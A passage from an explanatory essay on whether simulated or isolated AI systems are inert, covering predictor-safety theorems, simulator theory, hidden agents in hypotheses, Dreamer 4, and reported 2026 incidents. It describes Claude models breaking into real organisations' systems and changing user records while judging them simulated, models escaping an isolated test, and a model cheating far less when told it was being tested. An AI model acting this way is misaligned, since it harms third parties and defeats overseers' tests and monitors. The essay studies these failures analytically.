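The other part is *consequence-invariant* training. Training must not reward a predictor, or select it over another, because of what happens when people use its predictions. This rules out reinforcement learning from real-world results. It also rules out comparing several versions after release and keeping the one whose predictions turned out best, which is the same kind of feedback as the programmer's habit of keeping impressive printouts. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. People can later observe those effects and add them to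 the data for a future training run, so a series of runs isn't isolated in the way that each run is.

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

We group randomly initialised predictors by how badly they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is at most one in a million and C is at most 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000.

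Those numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a really harmful plan would need many wrong answers that fit together, and few predictors would produce these by accident. They argue that C is small because nothing in consequence-invariant training favours dangerous predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish either.

It also covers only harm of this coordinated kind. It does not cover a single wrong answer about a floodgate, honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between predictors, or agents built around the predictor. If the assumptions hold, we have good reason to think that the predictor is indifferent to us, but not that its answers are harmless. *AI Safety* (2026) accordingly treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, with independent checks and operational controls around it.

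### The simulator and its characters

A predictor without goals may still have to predict things that do have goals. Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and much of that text is about people who are trying to get something. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues for distinguishing the network from the characters in its output. The network is like the rules of the Game of Life, and a character is like a glider that those rules produce. Similarly, we attribute a wrong exam answer to the student rather than to the laws of physics that govern the student's brain.

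On this view, asking whether GPT (OpenAI's family of language models) is an agent combines two questions, one about the network and one about the characters it simulates, as with the host and the mouse. The network will continue a story so that a smuggler succeeds or so that the police catch him, depending on how the story begins. The smuggler has a goal, at least within the story, and the network doesn't share it. The essay also proposes that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the limit of its own power. If that is right, we can't infer anything about the characters' goals from evidence that the network has none.

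These characters differ from the mouse because what they write exists in our world. When the mouse moves right, nothing in our world moves right, but when a character in a chat writes a letter, we can read the letter and post it. Simulated text is still text, just as simulated multiplication is still multiplication. "It's only a character" is therefore a poor reason to call a language model inert while anyone is reading what the character writes.

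In *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, Marks (2024) goes further and holds that simulating an optimiser, meaning anything that steers the world towards states it prefers, amounts to creating one. Marks accepts that a simulator isn't a single persistent agent and that many of its characters aren't agents either, but expects some optimisers inside it to try to get more computing power from it. Those optimisers would have an interest in the host, like the mouse's interest in the plug.

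Marks also argues that we can't prove simulated agents share our goals just by inspecting their design. Suppose one agent builds another that acts only when it has proved the action serves their common goal. To trust it, the first agent must be sure that whatever the second proves is true. But a consistent mathematical system can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, so if both agents reason from the same axioms, the first can't be sure.

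This limit applies only to complete proofs about agents that reason at least as powerfully as whoever is checking them. We can read the learning mouse's code and see that it only compares two tallies. For more complicated agents, we can still collect ordinary evidence. Marks proposes first running a shorter or coarser version of the simulation on a weaker simulator, then running the full version only if an evaluator finds nothing dangerous. Marks acknowledges that the evaluator may be too weak and that an agent's behaviour may change abruptly in the full version.

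Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful in *Conditioning Predictive Models* about using predictors safely, if we are careful about what we ask them to predict. They compare a language model's training data to the view from a camera. The model learns about the world to predict what the camera will show next, and a prompt supplies what the camera has already shown. They hope such a model would be *myopic*, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and doesn't use early predictions to make later ones easier.

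The model may predict the output of a malicious AI without our realising it. If we ask for a brilliant research paper from some future year, a good predictor will account for who is likely to have written it, and by then that may be an AI with its own goals. Hubinger and colleagues compare the result to a person doing their best to imitate a malicious superintelligence. We shouldn't trust that person, even if they aren't malicious themselves.

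They would try to prevent this by writing prompts that make a human author much more likely. But we can give the model only observations, such as a page that appears to come from a certain newspaper, and it infers what produced them. If the page reported that Evan Hubinger had left the San Francisco Bay Area, the model might infer that he was going home to his family. If the page also said that he grew up in the Bay Area, the model might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

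All this assumes that the network is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and a deceptive agent that seeks power. They are unsure whether a model can still be described as a predictor after developers have trained it further on human feedback. Bengio and colleagues (2025) say this training typically makes a language model goal-directed. The distinction between network and character is therefore more reliable for a model trained only to predict text than for the assistants most people use.

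### Agents inside a hypothesis

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility that a predictor could be influenced by agents that exist only in its hypotheses. An ideal predictor would consider every program that could have produced its data and give more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might develop in a few of those universes. These beings could work out that such predictors exist and deliberately reproduce the data that one predictor receives. Their output would be correct for long enough that the predictor came to rely on it, and would then change in whatever way suited them.

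If this could happen, it would combine the worst features of the earlier cases. The predictor has no goals, and the agents are in a universe with no causal connection to ours. Yet they try to influence us, and they succeed if we act on the predictions.

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that such hypotheses would get much weight. First, adding hidden goals to a theory lengthens its description, and each extra bit halves its initial probability. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable, and elaborate goals would take many more. Second, real predictors have limited computing power, so a network that used some of it to plan a takeover would have less left for making accurate predictions.

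The argument from length works against a theory that somebody has made longer by adding an agent, but Christiano's agents develop from simple laws, as we presumably did, and need no separate description. Suppose the honest explanation of the data needs 200 bits for our laws of physics and 100 to specify where in our universe the data come from. If the rival explanation needs 150 bits for simpler laws and 120 to find the inhabitants' output, it is 30 bits shorter and starts out about a billion times more probable. These numbers are invented, and different ones could just as easily favor the honest explanation. Nobody knows the real ones, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations until the inhabitants change their output.

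The argument from limited computing power is better, at least for systems that anyone could build. A network that can barely predict the next sentence isn't going to simulate a universe until life develops in it. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the same paper's claim that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power. If hidden agents are absent only because computing power is limited, adding more might allow them to arise. Bengio and colleagues do say that the threat needs more research.

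The 2026 theorem doesn't settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues consider the possibility that a predictor explains its data through a hidden strategic actor, and reply that sustained harm would still require a rare pattern of errors. But they define errors as departures from the ideal predictor and measure harm using its probabilities. They say that whether those probabilities reflect the real hazards is a separate question. If Christiano is right, the probabilities may not reflect them, and better training would then bring the actual predictor closer to a bad ideal.

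I doubt this is a serious risk for present systems, which don't come close to considering every possible program. It is still a useful test for the word "inert", because the imagined agents could influence us even though they have no body, no host of their own and no causal connection with us. They could do so only if somebody read the predictions and acted on them.

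## Evidence from AI systems run in sealed and connected settings

Nobody can test Christiano's thought experiment, but developers do move AI systems between closed and open settings. None of these systems was fully isolated, because people supplied outside data, read the results, or left an internet connection open. Their behavior is therefore evidence about what connecting a system changes, but not about whether a fully isolated computation is an agent.

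### Practising in an imitation of the game

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a program that learned to play the video game Minecraft partly by practising in an imitation of it. Players dig up materials and turn them into tools, which let them dig up rarer materials. Diamonds come late in this sequence. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get one.

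The training had three stages:

1. A neural network learned to predict the next frame of video from the earlier frames and the player's actions. Its data were 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing.
2. The same network learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task, such as making a pickaxe.
3. The network generated imaginary games, each starting from a moment in the recordings, and the policy practised in them. Training made an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected and less likely if it led to a worse one, without letting the policy drift too far from how people play.

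During the third stage, nothing the policy did reached the actual game. Hafner and colleagues then tested it there in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world and starting with nothing. The policy made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made an iron one in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A version that had only imitated people did worse, especially on the harder items, so practicing in games simulated inside the network improved play in the actual game.

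People who played inside the imitation could complete 14 of 16 set tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the imitation retained only the last 9.6 seconds, and the items a player was carrying sometimes changed by themselves.

In a choice like the mouse's, errors like these in the simulated world matter only if they change which action is best. Suppose we train the learning mouse in a simulation that wrongly sets the chance of keeping its footing at 0.6, then move it to a world where the chance is 0.75. It learns to go right in the simulation, which is also best in the other world, so it gets the cheese 70% of the time there. If the simulation sets the chance at 0.4 instead, the mouse learns to go left and gets the cheese only 30% of the time after the move. The mouse got the cheese 58% of the time in both simulations, so we could not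 have predicted this difference from its training scores.

By the adaptation test, the system adapted in the third stage to consequences that never happened in Minecraft. This counts against the view that a system can acquire real skills only through real effects. It is weaker evidence about sealed simulations, because everything the network had learned about Minecraft came from recordings of the game. A policy trained in a world that its programmers had made up would not have that advantage. Minecraft is also a program itself. Hafner and colleagues trained another world model on recordings of robots, but people steered the imaginary robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would carry over to a physical robot.

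### Connected without knowing it

The developers of Dreamer 4 decided when to move it into the actual game. In 2026, several AI models worked on the open internet while their testers thought the models were cut off from it.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that versions of its language model, Claude, had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a longer report it published in September, added a fourth case. In each test, the model had to break into the computers of a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

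| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Lost its intended target and broke into an unrelated system while looking for it | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and downloaded and changed user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
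| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried repeatedly to give up on a task that had become impossible, then entered a third party's machine | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

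As McGregor and colleagues describe, we can explain the same behavior with different goals if we also attribute different beliefs. Mythos 5 might have been careful about real people but mistaken about where it was, or it might have been willing to attack anything, real or not, if that helped with the task. Both explanations fit what it did, so Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original record with edited information and looked at what it did next.

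Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without them. When Anthropic inserted a flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model's actions did depend on whether the target was real, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

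The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 already wrote that its target was real, and further evidence of this had no effect. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which it touched the real system from 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The internal research model had stopped by itself, but it did so within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. It always stopped when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when Anthropic started it with a statement that the situation was simulated.

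### Isolation and the belief in it

These models' statements about their isolation were therefore a poor guide to whether they were isolated. Three of them were wrong about what they could reach or who it belonged to, and Opus 4.7 was wrong about what it had permission to do. None of this required a change in the models' policies. A configuration error only changes the observations a policy receives, and the same policy may or may not respond differently.

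An agent can't distinguish two world models that would give it exactly the same observations, but Mythos 5's observations contained plenty of clues for telling the two apart. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly labelled about 1% of the results as coming from real systems.

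Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It also found *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing the task when this could do harm. Anthropic considers the incidents serious, but found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide what happened and no coordination between models. It thinks the problem is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything.

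Much of these models' training takes place in simulated settings, where "this is only a simulation" is true. Anthropic suggests that this may bias them towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing around it was real. Those episodes harmed nobody outside the simulation, but they may have encouraged a dangerous habit, since the same network later had access to the internet.

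The mistaken belief also made safeguards less effective. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have flagged about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, but it flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

This can also happen without a configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated repeats the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently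 attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

A system can also end its own isolation. According to Anthropic's July report, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. This complicates the claim that a simulation is inert because it is cut off. We can check that claim for the simulated mouse by inspecting the host, because nothing the mouse does can affect its isolation. But if a program is good at finding flaws in computer systems, how well its isolation holds depends partly on the program itself.

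### When a model suspects a test

Developers mostly learn how a model behaves by testing it in closed settings before release. This works only if behaviour in the test is a fair sample of behaviour elsewhere, and it may not be if the model suspects it is being tested.

In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it classifies a task as a likely test and badly whenever it doesn't. If it classifies 95 of 100 test runs as likely tests, we see five bad runs and conclude that it is fairly safe. If it classifies only 10 of every 100 tasks that way after its release, it behaves badly in the other 90. Its policy hasn't changed, but the tests mostly sampled how it behaves when it classifies a task as a likely test. Monitoring the model after its release could reveal the bad runs, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring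 possible are weakening, judging by AISI's tests of models before release.

A model can suspect a test without acting differently because of it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes a figure on this from the report that Anthropic published with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, investigators linked awareness of a test to a particular choice by the model in 43% of the records they examined, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that these figures don't show whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

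A small experiment does measure an effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line announcing that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour:

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

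The work took a couple of days and covers only one obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the newer model's drop is large, and anyone who ran only the version with the line would have badly underestimated how often it cheats.

In the incidents, by contrast, the belief that nothing was real was associated with more harm. When Anthropic recreated the security exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of its surroundings was fake. This was correct, since the whole exercise was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about what the rates imply for the real internet.

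A closed test can make a model look better than it is if the model infers that it is being measured, or worse if it infers that nobody can get hurt. I don't see how a single correction could deal with both. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. That seems right, because the model's reasons for that conclusion were often poor. But the advice helps only with bad behaviour that we see, so it can't correct for a model that behaves well because it suspects a test.

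The learning mouse doesn't have this problem. Its two tallies contain nothing about the host, so a sealed test of the mouse is fair. The problem arises only when a system can form some idea of the world outside its simulation and its policy responds to that idea.

### How much behaviour can tell us

Even a system that never suspected a test would be hard to predict in a new setting. Bellot and colleagues work out how hard, under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the agent has a world model and always chooses what that model predicts will be best, and that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it is right about what each of its decisions leads to in the environment where it was observed.

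Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI that chooses between treatments A and B. We have seen how well each treatment works, including how often it works in patients with a certain level of blood pressure, which 40% of patients have. Now we want to use the AI on patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit everything we have seen. In the first, A would now work for 20% of patients and B for 80%. In the second, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. An AI would have behaved the same way so far with either model, but it would now prescribe B with the first and A with the second.

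Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision in a new situation z. In the simplest case, where each decision either succeeds or fails and the agent has no other information to go on, we can rule out B if and only if there is some alternative A with

P(z and success, if A) + P(z and failure, if B) > 1

Both probabilities come from the environment where we watched the agent. Let z be "the host is connected", and suppose the agent's choice doesn't affect this. If 80% of the runs were connected, and in those runs A always succeeded and B always failed, the sum is 1.6, which is above 1, so we can rule out B. If only 40% were connected, the sum is 0.8 and we can't, even though B failed every time. Neither term can be larger than the share of connected runs, so we can rule something out only if more than half the runs were connected. If almost all the runs were sealed,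 the sum is close to zero.

The condition is so strict because the connected runs may have been unusual. Perhaps the engineers connected the host only for easy tasks, and B would do well on harder ones. The agent may know or believe this even if its behaviour has never shown it.

The third theorem shows that if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed, and nothing specifies how, we can't rule out any decision in any situation, whatever we have observed. Prediction is even harder without the favourable assumptions. If we don't know how the agent's real goal relates to the one we have been measuring, its past behaviour puts no limit on what it will prefer in the new setting. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Mythos 5, since it was unclear whether avoiding harm to real people was among the model's goals.

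These are limits on what we can prove from behaviour alone if we allow any world model that fits the observations. They don't imply that behaviour usually changes when a system moves between settings. Dreamer 4 kept much of its skill. Its developers had reason to expect this because they could check how closely the imitation matched the game. We can read the learning mouse's code. For larger systems, knowing some of the causes at work narrows the range of possible world models.

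Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing an agent in several environments gives tighter bounds than observing it in one. Data about the new environment can also help if the agent has the same data, but it isn't always enough. In their example of a hospital with older patients, 90% have high blood pressure instead of 40%, and the bound still doesn't rule out either treatment.

Anthropic's reruns are an informal version of watching an agent in several environments. Each edited record put Mythos 5 in a slightly different situation, and together the reruns revealed more than the original incident had. But in the longer reruns, another Claude model made up the outside world's responses, so Mythos 5 was in a closed setting even then.
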